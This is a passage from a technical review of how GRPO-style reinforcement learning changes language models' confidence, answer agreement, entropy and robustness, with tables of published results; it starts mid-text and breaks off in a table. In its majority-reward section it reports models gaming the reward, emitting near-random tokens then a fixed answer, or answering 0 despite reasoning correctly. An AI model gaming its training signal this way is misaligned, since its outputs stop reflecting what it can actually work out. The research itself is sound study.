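In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence became a better guide to which answers were right, while Qwen2.5-7B's became misleading. Outside mathematics, Qwen3-8B lost accuracy and its calibration error grew. This result fits the by-product account better, because training on mathematics gave the model no new evidence about factual questions. But a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how its answers are distributed.

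Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average log-probability per token of both right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Right responses generally had the higher average before training, and GRPO narrowed the gap. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded either high token entropy, with weights of 0.001 and 0.002, or low token entropy, with a weight of −0.001. The model was most over-confident with the reward for low entropy, followed by ordinary GRPO, and least over-confident with the larger reward for high entropy.

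Part of this result follows from the definitions. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the expected log-probability of its tokens is the negative of its token entropy, so a setting that raises entropy has to lower log-probability. The gap between right and wrong responses may also narrow partly because log-probabilities can't go above zero. If right responses moved from −0.30 to −0.02 per token and wrong ones from −0.50 to −0.04, the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02 even if the ranking of every response stayed the same. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' results on AIME 2024, where token probability separated right from wrong responses almost as well after training as before. But the entropy term carries no information about whether an answer is right, so if changing it changes how probable the model makes its wrong responses, that probability can't depend only on the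 model's grounds for them.

Wrong runs can have high token probabilities and still disagree. If each token has a probability of 0.98, any particular 1,000-token response has a probability of only about two in a billion, and the different responses could all reach the same answer or many different ones. None of these results measures how often wrong answers match before and after RLVR. The closest figure, from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, shows that wrong majorities became more common but not how large they were.

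### Certainty about outcomes that are uncertain

A model that is confident in its answer to a mathematics problem may have worked it out. When a question's outcome is partly random, the best possible answer is a probability such as 0.8. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used such questions to test whether the training algorithm itself makes models overconfident.

Their simplest experiment used 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The model was a table of probabilities limited to values from 0.01 to 0.99. When it predicted "yes" with probability p, its reward was the log-likelihood of the observed answer, log p for yes and log(1 − p) for no. This reward is highest on average when p equals the true rate, but GRPO drove the model to 0.99 in every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 in every category below it. Every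 run would therefore predict 0.99 for a category with a true rate of 0.55. PPO and RLOO, which compute advantages differently, gave accurate probabilities.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether turning a given gene off or down would have a strong effect on a cell. The table gives results for genes the model hadn't trained on.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
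|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The four models were about equally accurate at predicting yes or no, so GRPO's extra certainty did not improve its accuracy. Bereket and Leskovec trace the extra certainty to the step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the runs in a group predict 0.8 while the other half predict 0.9. The reward for predicting 0.9 is 0.12 higher when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each occurs, the gain is 0.09 and the loss is 0.14, so 0.8 correctly gets the higher average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. The prediction of 0.9 then has an advantage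 of +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, or +0.6 on average, so training moves the model towards it. The distortion grows as the predictions become more extreme.

The experiment shows that a scaling factor can make runs converge on a confident answer without evidence for it. This doesn't explain over-confidence in ordinary RLVR, where the answer key always gives a particular answer the same mark, so dividing by the standard deviation can't rank a worse answer above a better one. Clipping affects token entropy but made no difference to calibration in these tests.

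### When the reward is agreement itself

Some researchers have trained models without an answer key by rewarding each run for matching the most common answer in its group. Their experiments show what happens when agreement itself is the training goal.

The majority reward raises accuracy at first because the model's most common answer is right more often than a single run. Suppose a model is right in 40% of single runs, and its most common answer is right on 60% of questions. If training makes the model always give its most common answer and changes nothing else, single-run accuracy rises to 60%. The runs then agree on every question, including the 40% that the model gets wrong, so agreement no longer helps identify which answers to trust. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges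 to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 runs on each of 16 problems per step. They compared it with the same training using the answer key and tested both on recent AIME and AMC contests. On two of the three training sets, the majority reward roughly matched the best accuracy reached with the answer key. On all three, peak single-try accuracy with the majority reward was about double the base model's.

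On the third set, 17,398 problems collected for DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level reached with true answers, then collapsed. At the same time, the model's reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its base. Its responses became nearly random tokens followed by the same answer, almost regardless of the question. The same collapse happened on one of the other sets after more than two passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving an identical response to every question earns the maximum reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics. They suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

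They also trained on the test questions, without the correct answers, and found that majority votes on those questions became more accurate. A vote over many samples already tends to return the model's most common answer, so the training probably changed some of those answers from wrong to right. Training on questions where the majority was right may have improved the model's reasoning on others.

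*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a reward for matching the majority answer, came to answer 0 to unrelated problems. In one, it had to find how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. All the runs agreed on 0, so the reward was 1, even though this agreement didn't reflect what the model could work out.

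An answer key normally prevents agreement on a wrong answer from rising, because it gives that answer a reward of 0 and any correct run in the group a reward of 1. But when every run in the group is wrong, GRPO has no signal to learn from. RLVR could therefore leave agreement on a wrong answer in place on the hardest questions, or strengthen it through training on other questions, without ever rewarding that answer.

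A related method rewards low token entropy, which means rewarding certainty about tokens rather than matching answers. Jin and colleagues tried a mild version, combining a negative entropy weight with true rewards, and it further narrowed the gap between right and wrong responses.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a reward for correctness leaves models over-confident, the obvious remedy is to reward calibration as well. The best-known method is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model writes a confidence c after its answer, and, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, its reward is

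R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.6, a model that states 0.6 expects 0.36, while one that always states 1 expects 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model still gains by being right more often. Rewarding calibration alone would not have this property: as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) note in *CALIBER*, a model could then do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

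Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, DCPO, which scores the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence only for calibration. The table gives their results for stated confidence on AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

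RLCR's loss of 7.2 points amounts to about two problems out of 30. Over all five tests, its accuracy was 56.5%, only 0.9 points below GRPO's 57.4% when both models had to state a confidence. Lee and Lee found a loss of 2 points in mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B but 7 points for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Ma and colleagues argue that such a trade-off is inherent. They prove that, for an over-confident model whose right answers tend to be its more confident ones, the direction that improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration. Intuitively, favouring right answers also favours confident ones, which raises average confidence further. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when computing the calibration gradient, and higher accuracy by itself brings an over-confident model closer to calibration. Including that effect in the gradient removes the conflict for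 squared error, because the average confidence of right runs can't exceed that of wrong runs by more than 1. The trade-off that both groups measured may instead come from noisy updates or from using one reward to train two skills.

Calibration error can also fall without confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 0.6 has no calibration error, yet its confidence is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC, which measures this separation, didn't improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

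Wang and colleagues attribute this to the confidence the model states before training. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of responses initially stated a confidence below 0.5, even among wrong answers. A model can learn only from confidence values it samples, and the gradient for each value is proportional to its probability, the same factor that favours common solutions in the theory of concentration. So training mostly shifted probability among a few high confidence values. To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on its own responses with the stated confidence rewritten. They set each new value halfway between the response's correctness (0 or 1) and the model's success rate over 50 runs on that question, and they balance the data so that low values appear as often as high ones. This improved both calibration and discrimination under five training methods.

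Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, report the same clustering under GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. They computed the effective number of confidence values a model uses, 1/Σ p_v², where p_v is the share of responses that state the value v. This is one divided by the agreement rate, calculated for stated confidence instead of answers. The result was in single digits for all three methods, so right and wrong answers often came with the same stated confidence. The base model already showed the pattern, so RLVR didn't create it. Instead of sampling a number, Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and read the model's confidence from their relative probabilities.

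These findings are hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' high AUROC for RLCR and their description of DCPO's confidence as balanced and continuous. All three groups trained on mathematics problems from the same collection, DeepScaleR, so the training questions probably don't explain the conflict, although some of Fan and colleagues' clustering results are for code. It is still unclear how far a calibration reward teaches a model to recognise its mistakes.

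The model may still represent doubt internally when it doesn't express it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B factual questions and fitted a linear probe to its hidden states just before each answer. On SimpleQA, where the model was right only 6.6% of the time, the calibration error was 0.661 for its stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. But the probe mainly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Its AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.650, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The study didn't compare the model before and after RLVR, so it can't show whether training caused the mismatch between internal doubt and stated confidence or whether the mismatch was already there.

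An estimate of how often a model will answer a question correctly could still reveal when its runs agree on a wrong answer. Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates the share of its runs that will be right, and afterwards it estimates whether its answer is right. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the calibration error of the best single-estimate method but lowered accuracy by up to 2.1 points. If the first estimate were reliable, a user who saw an estimate of 0.05 on a question where 82% of pairs of runs agree could tell that the shared answer is probably wrong.

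A warning of low confidence would not change how often the model's answers agree. DCPO, for example, does not apply its calibration reward to the tokens that produce the answer. A model trained this way could state 5% confidence after a wrong answer and still give that same answer in every run.

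## Can agreement rise without a fall in entropy?

If runs agree after RLVR only because the model chooses its tokens less randomly, then making the choices more random again should bring back the lost solutions, and training that keeps token entropy high should keep the answers spread out. Researchers have tested the first prediction by raising the temperature of trained models, and the second by changing the training.

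### Raising the temperature of a trained model

Yue and colleagues measured the token entropy of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on several benchmarks at temperature 0.6. They then raised the temperature of the SimpleRL-Zoo version, trained from the same model, until its entropy matched. On AMC 2023, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to about 0.47, the base model's level. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

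This rules out the simplest version of the low-entropy explanation. If RLVR had only lowered the model's effective temperature, raising it again would have restored the base model exactly. Training must also have changed which options are more likely than others, or by how much.

The test doesn't show that the missing solutions are gone, because raising the temperature is a poor way to recover a rare choice. Suppose the base model takes a second method 30% of the time and the trained model takes it 1% of the time. At temperature 0.6, these probabilities become 20% and 0.05%. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increases its probability to 0.6%, still more than 30 times lower than the base model's. If the test also used top-p of 0.95, as Yue and colleagues' main experiments did, the trained model would never take the second method.

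Two models with the same average entropy can also differ in where that entropy lies. The base model might be uncertain about which method to use, while the trained model, at its higher temperature, might be uncertain about how to word a sentence. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's pass@k stayed fairly stable as the temperature changed, while the base model's fell at temperatures above 1.0. Much of the variation that temperature adds to a trained model may therefore have little effect on the answer. But they didn't measure how often the answers matched in these tests.

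### Token entropy up, answer entropy down

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of entropy directly. They sampled 32 runs per question from four starting models and five trained versions, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, with the value before training first.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Tokens per run |
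|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

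Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark. Token entropy fell for three models but rose for ProRL and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The DAPO model's answer entropy fell from the equivalent of five equally likely answers per question to the equivalent of fewer than two, even as its individual tokens became less predictable. The two measures also differ, though by less, when comparing the two 7-billion-parameter models, which share a starting model. Skywork-OR1 has the lower token entropy of the two but slightly more varied answers on all five benchmarks.

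These figures measure answer entropy, H, which puts a lower bound of e^(−H) on the agreement rate. Two runs of the trained ProRL or DAPO model must therefore agree at least about half the time on average.

The two entropies can move in opposite directions because a run contains thousands of choices and only one final answer. The entropy of a whole response splits into two parts:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response given its answer)

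The left side is the sum of the token entropies along a run, averaged over runs. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough total of 260 nats for the DAPO model at the start of training and 1,450 nats at the end. The answer accounts for 0.61 nats of the final total. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how the run reaches its answer, so the total can grow a great deal while the answers converge. ProRL's total fell from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats even though its entropy per token rose, because its runs became shorter.

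Agreement could rise without a fall in entropy if training makes runs longer by adding checks. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of runs, and training teaches it checks that catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 1% of runs now end in a wrong answer, so the answers agree more because more of them are correct. Each run also contains extra sentences, in which the model has to choose when to check, what to check and how to write it, and these choices could keep entropy from falling. But a model that always uses one method and varies only the wording would show similar agreement and entropy.

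The result is therefore evidence against equating agreement with low token entropy. Reasoning paths may still have narrowed, but Wu and colleagues did not measure that here. In their earlier counts, ProRL lost more questions than it gained, so its higher token entropy did not prevent a net loss of coverage. Both models whose token entropy rose were also trained with clipping limits meant to encourage exploration, which may explain some of the extra entropy.

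### Fewer different wrong answers

The Minerva results can also show what happened to the wrong answers. On a question with accuracy a and one right answer, answer entropy is

H = h(a) + (1 − a) · H_wrong

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a), and H_wrong is the entropy of the answers among the wrong runs alone. The starting model for DAPO-Qwen-32B had an accuracy of 24.6% on Minerva and an average answer entropy of 2.27. The first term can contribute at most 0.56 at that accuracy, so the wrong runs must have had an average entropy of at least 2.3. After training, accuracy was 32.5% and answer entropy 0.96. Even if the wrong runs supplied all of it, their average entropy was at most 1.4. In equivalent terms, the wrong runs went from about ten equally likely answers to about four.

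Accuracy rose by only 8 points, so the rise in agreement probably affected many questions that the model still got wrong. Token entropy on Minerva rose from 0.28 to 0.44 over the same training. At least in this case, the model's mistakes seem to have become more alike while its tokens became less predictable. That fits the by-product account better than the firm-view account, which predicts that wrong answers stay scattered.

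The rise in agreement may also come partly from how the answers were counted. Wu and colleagues counted every incomplete response as the same answer, "NA", so an increase in unfinished or unreadable runs would look like agreement. The DAPO model had trained only on problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva answers are expressions or physical quantities. It also scored 92.8% on AMC 2023 but only 80.8% on the generally easier MATH500, which suggests that the program may have misread some of its answers. Counting "NA" separately would show how much of the concentration reflects real agreement.

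### Keeping entropy up during training

A common way to preserve entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. The bonus has no effect if it is too small and makes entropy climb without limit if it is too large. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive version from Skywork-OR1, which applies the bonus only when token entropy is below a target. Its weight rises by a fixed amount at each step below the target and falls by the same amount at each step above it.

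The target was 0.366, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RLVR. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then rose and fluctuated around the target. Single-try accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% under ordinary GRPO. That difference amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems, so it doesn't establish that high entropy helps. The result does show that this model could gain accuracy without a lasting fall in entropy.

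The same training did worse than ordinary GRPO on two other benchmarks. Single-try accuracy was 68.5% against 75.4% on AMC 2023, and 6.3% against 12.4% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The next table compares this method with others that Jin and colleagues tried on the same model. "Other tasks" averages LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

| Training | Final token entropy | Mathematics, one try | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, one try |
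|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% |
| Reweighting correct runs | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

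Clip-Cov and KL-Cov come from Cui and colleagues' work on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Both restrict updates on tokens where that covariance is high, Clip-Cov by clipping and KL-Cov by penalizing drift. The last method, Jin and colleagues' own, builds on their finding that correct runs cause most of the fall in entropy. It raises the weight of those runs by 0.05 whenever entropy is above 0.2 and lowers it by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2.

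Among these models, accuracy in mathematics is only weakly related to final entropy. The model with the entropy term in the advantage and the one with the higher adaptive target are almost equally accurate, but their entropies differ by a factor of 18. Pass@64 is higher for all five models that kept their entropy up. Clip-Cov raised pass@64 by 4.5 points without lowering single-try accuracy, the best evidence in the table that some of the lost coverage was avoidable.

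The link between entropy and performance also varied by task. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the model's entropy and its scores. For pass@64, the correlation was positive on all five mathematics tests, from 0.13 to 0.59. For single-try accuracy on those tests, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42, so lower entropy did not reliably go with better answers. The single-try correlation was 0.63 on IF-Eval and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench.

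The LiveCodeBench result may partly come from the sampling settings. Every model was sampled at temperature 1 without top-p, and one stray token can break an otherwise correct program. A high-entropy model might do better at a lower temperature, so a lower temperature would allow a fairer comparison of single-try accuracy.

In theory, accuracy can rise without a fall in entropy, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. A model gives one wrong response with probability 0.9 and one right response with probability 0.1. An update that multiplies the odds of the right response by nine brings both probabilities to 0.5, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. Applying the same update again raises the probability of the right response to 0.9, and entropy returns to 0.33. Accuracy rises both times, but entropy rises when the model starts out confidently wrong and falls when it starts out undecided.

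We can't tell from the scores in Jin and colleagues' table whether the answers agreed less when entropy stayed high. They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences in responses to AIME 2024 problems, and found that it had a correlation of 0.88 with entropy during training. But a model can raise that share by rewording the same solution, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the model used more methods.

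### Rewarding rarer correct solutions

A more direct remedy is to change how training divides probability among correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which penalises a model for favouring some correct responses over others. Ideally, the trained model never answers wrongly and gives every correct response the same probability.

In practice, UCPO changes the advantages of the correct runs in each group. With n correct runs, it gives run i the weight

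w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/q_i) / Σ_j (1/q_j)

where q_i is the run's probability relative to the other correct runs and τ sets the strength of the correction. It then multiplies the usual advantage by n · w_i. If three correct runs have relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the multipliers are 0.67, 0.83 and 1.5. The rarest run gets more than twice the push of the most common one, but the total advantage for correct runs stays the same. Wrong runs keep their usual advantage.

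The formula measures a solution's rarity by the probability of its whole text. This is a weakness, because the formula then favours an unusually worded copy of the common approach as well as a different approach. Longer texts also tend to be less probable, so a large difference in length could dominate the weights unless the implementation corrects for it.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared UCPO with ordinary GRPO and several earlier remedies. The table gives single-try accuracy and then pass@64 for four of the comparisons. Pass@K training rewards the model when at least one run in a set is right, and F-GRPO gives less weight to questions the model usually answers correctly.

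| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 31.4% / 69.0% |
| Pass@K training | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| F-GRPO | 39.1% / 77.4% | 46.7% / 81.2% | 31.8% / 71.6% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

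UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Single-try accuracy hardly changed for the two 7-billion-parameter models but fell by 2 points for the smallest model, a result the paper still describes as competitive. The largest gain on a single test, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, is a difference of four problems. The comparison shows that UCPO loses less coverage than GRPO, but it leaves out the starting models, so it doesn't establish whether UCPO keeps everything they could do.

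Pass@K training loses the most single-try accuracy, between 4.7 and 6.7 points. This is probably because once a set of answers contains a correct one, more correct answers add no reward. UCPO keeps the ordinary reward for each correct run and changes only how that reward is divided among the correct runs.

Lochab and colleagues calculated the share of equations in each correct run that appeared in no other correct run for the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.215 for UCPO and 0.154 for the entropy bonus. By this measure, the entropy bonus, which is meant to make the model less certain, produced less varied correct solutions than ordinary GRPO. Extra or irrelevant equations can raise the score, but it is a closer measure of differences in reasoning than a comparison of word sequences.

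There is a plausible mathematical reason why the entropy bonus fails. With a bonus of weight τ, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so wrong responses always keep some probability. If a question has 10 correct responses and a million wrong ones, a weight of 0.1 leaves only 18% of the probability on correct responses. Lochab and colleagues state that, with a small enough bonus, the optimal model spreads all its probability evenly over the correct responses, but it only approaches that even spread as the weight goes to zero. A language model can write vastly more wrong responses than correct ones, so a general bonus for variety mostly rewards variety among wrong responses.

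### Stored solutions and blended checkpoints

Two other remedies try to keep or recover solutions the model has already found. D'Aliberti and colleagues stored correct solutions during training and trained on them repeatedly, so that training kept reinforcing a solution after the model had stopped producing it. This helps when a group of runs happens to miss a solution, but it can preserve only solutions the model has produced at least once.

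They measured success by the variety among correct solutions. On three of their five tasks, including graph colouring, different solutions are also different final answers, so keeping variety necessarily means less agreement. Only on Countdown and algebra, where different solutions can give the same final answer, could a model keep both variety and agreement.

Zhou and Li's remedy needs no further training. They blended the later layers of the final Countdown model with those of an earlier checkpoint, which raised coverage of the valid solutions by 37% without lowering pass@1. A gain of that size would raise the final PPO model's coverage from 0.111 to about 0.15, still less than half of the 0.337 at step 50. Since the blended model regained some variety and stayed just as accurate, at least some of the loss was unnecessary for accuracy. The experiment can't show how blending affects agreement,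 because each Countdown question states the number that every correct run must reach.

### Agreement with several routes intact

Using several methods doesn't by itself lower a model's agreement rate. On a question with one right answer, that rate depends only on accuracy and on s, the chance that two wrong runs give the same answer. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method with probability 0.3 and by another with probability 0.1. If training multiplied both probabilities by 2.5, the model would always be right and its runs would always agree, but it would still use the second method a quarter of the time.

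Real training hasn't reached that ideal, but the results for UCPO and Clip-Cov suggest that most of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on losing as much coverage as ordinary GRPO does. Accuracy largely determines agreement on questions a model usually gets right, so repeated answers from a model trained with either method should agree on the correct answer about as often as they do under GRPO. That agreement would also be better evidence that the answer is right, because it would come from more than one line of reasoning.

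The effect on wrong answers is harder to predict. A model with more solution routes can go wrong in more ways, which should make its wrong answers more varied and lower s. But the routes might share an early misreading of the question, and then s would stay high. The main results for these remedies cover accuracy, pass@k and the variety of solutions, but not how often wrong runs give the same answer. If s fell under UCPO while accuracy held steady, the loss of routes would be part of the reason that models trained with GRPO repeat the same wrong answers.

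## Does the answer hold when the question is reworded or the model is challenged?

Sampling a model repeatedly on one prompt tests only whether its answer stays the same when tokens are chosen at random. The wording of the question stays fixed, and no user replies. A language model computes its probabilities from that exact text, so training could tie an answer, or a usual way of starting one, to particular words. All the runs on that prompt would then agree, as they also would if the model kept its answer when the question was reworded or a user challenged it.

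Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared a normally trained model with one trained until it had over-memorised its examples. The over-memorised model was more accurate on the original GSM8K prompts, but it scored 1.7 points below the normal model on average when a neutral opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" was added.

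Pres and colleagues distinguish two properties that a consistent model should have. Invariance means that the answer stays the same when a question is changed without altering its meaning, as in a paraphrase. Equivariance means that the answer changes accordingly when the meaning changes, for example when the question uses a different number.

### Paraphrased questions

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paraphrased each of 100 contest problems three times and sampled 16 runs per paraphrase. They compared DeepSeek-Math-7B with a version they fine-tuned themselves and with DeepSeek's own GRPO version. In the table, a model counts as solving a paraphrase if at least one of the 16 runs is right. The last two columns describe 48 runs on the original wording.

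| Model | Solved all three paraphrases | Solved at least one | Share of most common answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 22% | 7.4% | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 21% | 46% | 11.4% | 28.6 |
| GRPO | 20% | 45% | 10.5% | 9.8 |

The GRPO model solved all three paraphrases far more often than the base model, but no more often than the fine-tuned model in the comparison. These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek started GRPO from its own fine-tuned model, which wasn't included. DeepSeek also rewarded runs with a learned scoring model instead of a checking program.

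A low success rate can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a model is right in 5% of runs on each of three paraphrases of a problem, then with 16 independent runs per paraphrase it has a 91% chance of solving at least one paraphrase but only an 18% chance of solving all three.

The answer shares are also hard to interpret, because many of the GRPO model's runs probably had no readable answer. If all 48 runs had one, an average of 9.8 different answers would put the average share of the most common answer at 10.2% or higher, and it would be that low only if the runs were split evenly among the answers. The GRPO model's share was 10.5%, very close to this minimum.

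Outside mathematics, *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reworded the instructions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning lost 21% to 52% of their success rate. Pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 43% to 46%, but they started from low success rates, so it is unclear which group is more sensitive to wording.

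### Altered numbers

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned 86 of 100 AMC and AIME problems into templates with changeable numbers. In one, two cyclists ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, and the variants change their speeds. The table shows accuracy on the original problems, then average accuracy over the variants, for two base models and a trained version of each.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
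|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 36.9% → 22.7% | 10.8% → 7.9% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained | 65.6% → 54.4% | 34.0% → 22.3% | 9.2% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 33.4% → 27.4% | 8.8% → 7.9% | 3.5% → 2.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained | 92.3% → 85.7% | 51.7% → 50.9% | 37.3% → 32.2% |

The trained model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than its base model did in five of the six comparisons, but it lost fewer percentage points in only three. These results give little reason to think that RLVR made the models more dependent on the original numbers.

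Yao and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion using a stricter score, which gives credit only if the model solves all variants of a problem, usually five. They report average drops for RL-trained models of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. But those averages match their 7-billion-parameter results only if Qwen2.5-Math-7B is included, which was not RL-trained and lost 94.5%, 70.0% and 100%. Without it, the averages are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%. The strict score also penalises ordinary sampling noise. A model that is right in 80% of runs on every variant would solve all five only 33% of the time, an apparent drop of 59% even though changing the numbers in the problem did not affect its accuracy.

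Memorisation during pretraining could explain part of the losses. A model that has memorised an answer can give it every time without working it out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the model correctly completed more than half of the questions. The paper also found signs of memorisation on AMC and AIME 2024.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is repeating a remembered answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests this more directly by changing one number in a question and checking whether the model still gives the old answer. It tested only finished models, so its results don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

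### A different first step

The tests on Countdown and GSM8K showed that a trained model can often complete a solution when given an opening it no longer chooses itself, but they didn't measure whether its wrong answers stayed the same. Two other studies address the question in different ways.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. Among 16 responses to an AIME problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model used 3.2. The trained model usually began with some version of "Alright, I have this problem". Training raised single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

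The researchers also built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. At those positions, it used the trained model's preferred token. The hybrid scored 18.4%, so later choices contributed more than the opening. Within 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Much of the trained model's narrowing was therefore unnecessary for its accuracy.

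Opening the response with "Alright" changed how often the base model was right, even though the word contains no mathematics. A trained model might likewise do worse after an unfamiliar opening only because the new words lead to a worse style of response. The study didn't try other openings on the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the answer would have stayed the same.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on medical calculations, removed any stated answers from the models' chains of reasoning, and gave the rest of each chain to five other models.

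| Source of the reasoning | Agreement among the five, before → after GRPO | Accuracy of the five, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.44 |

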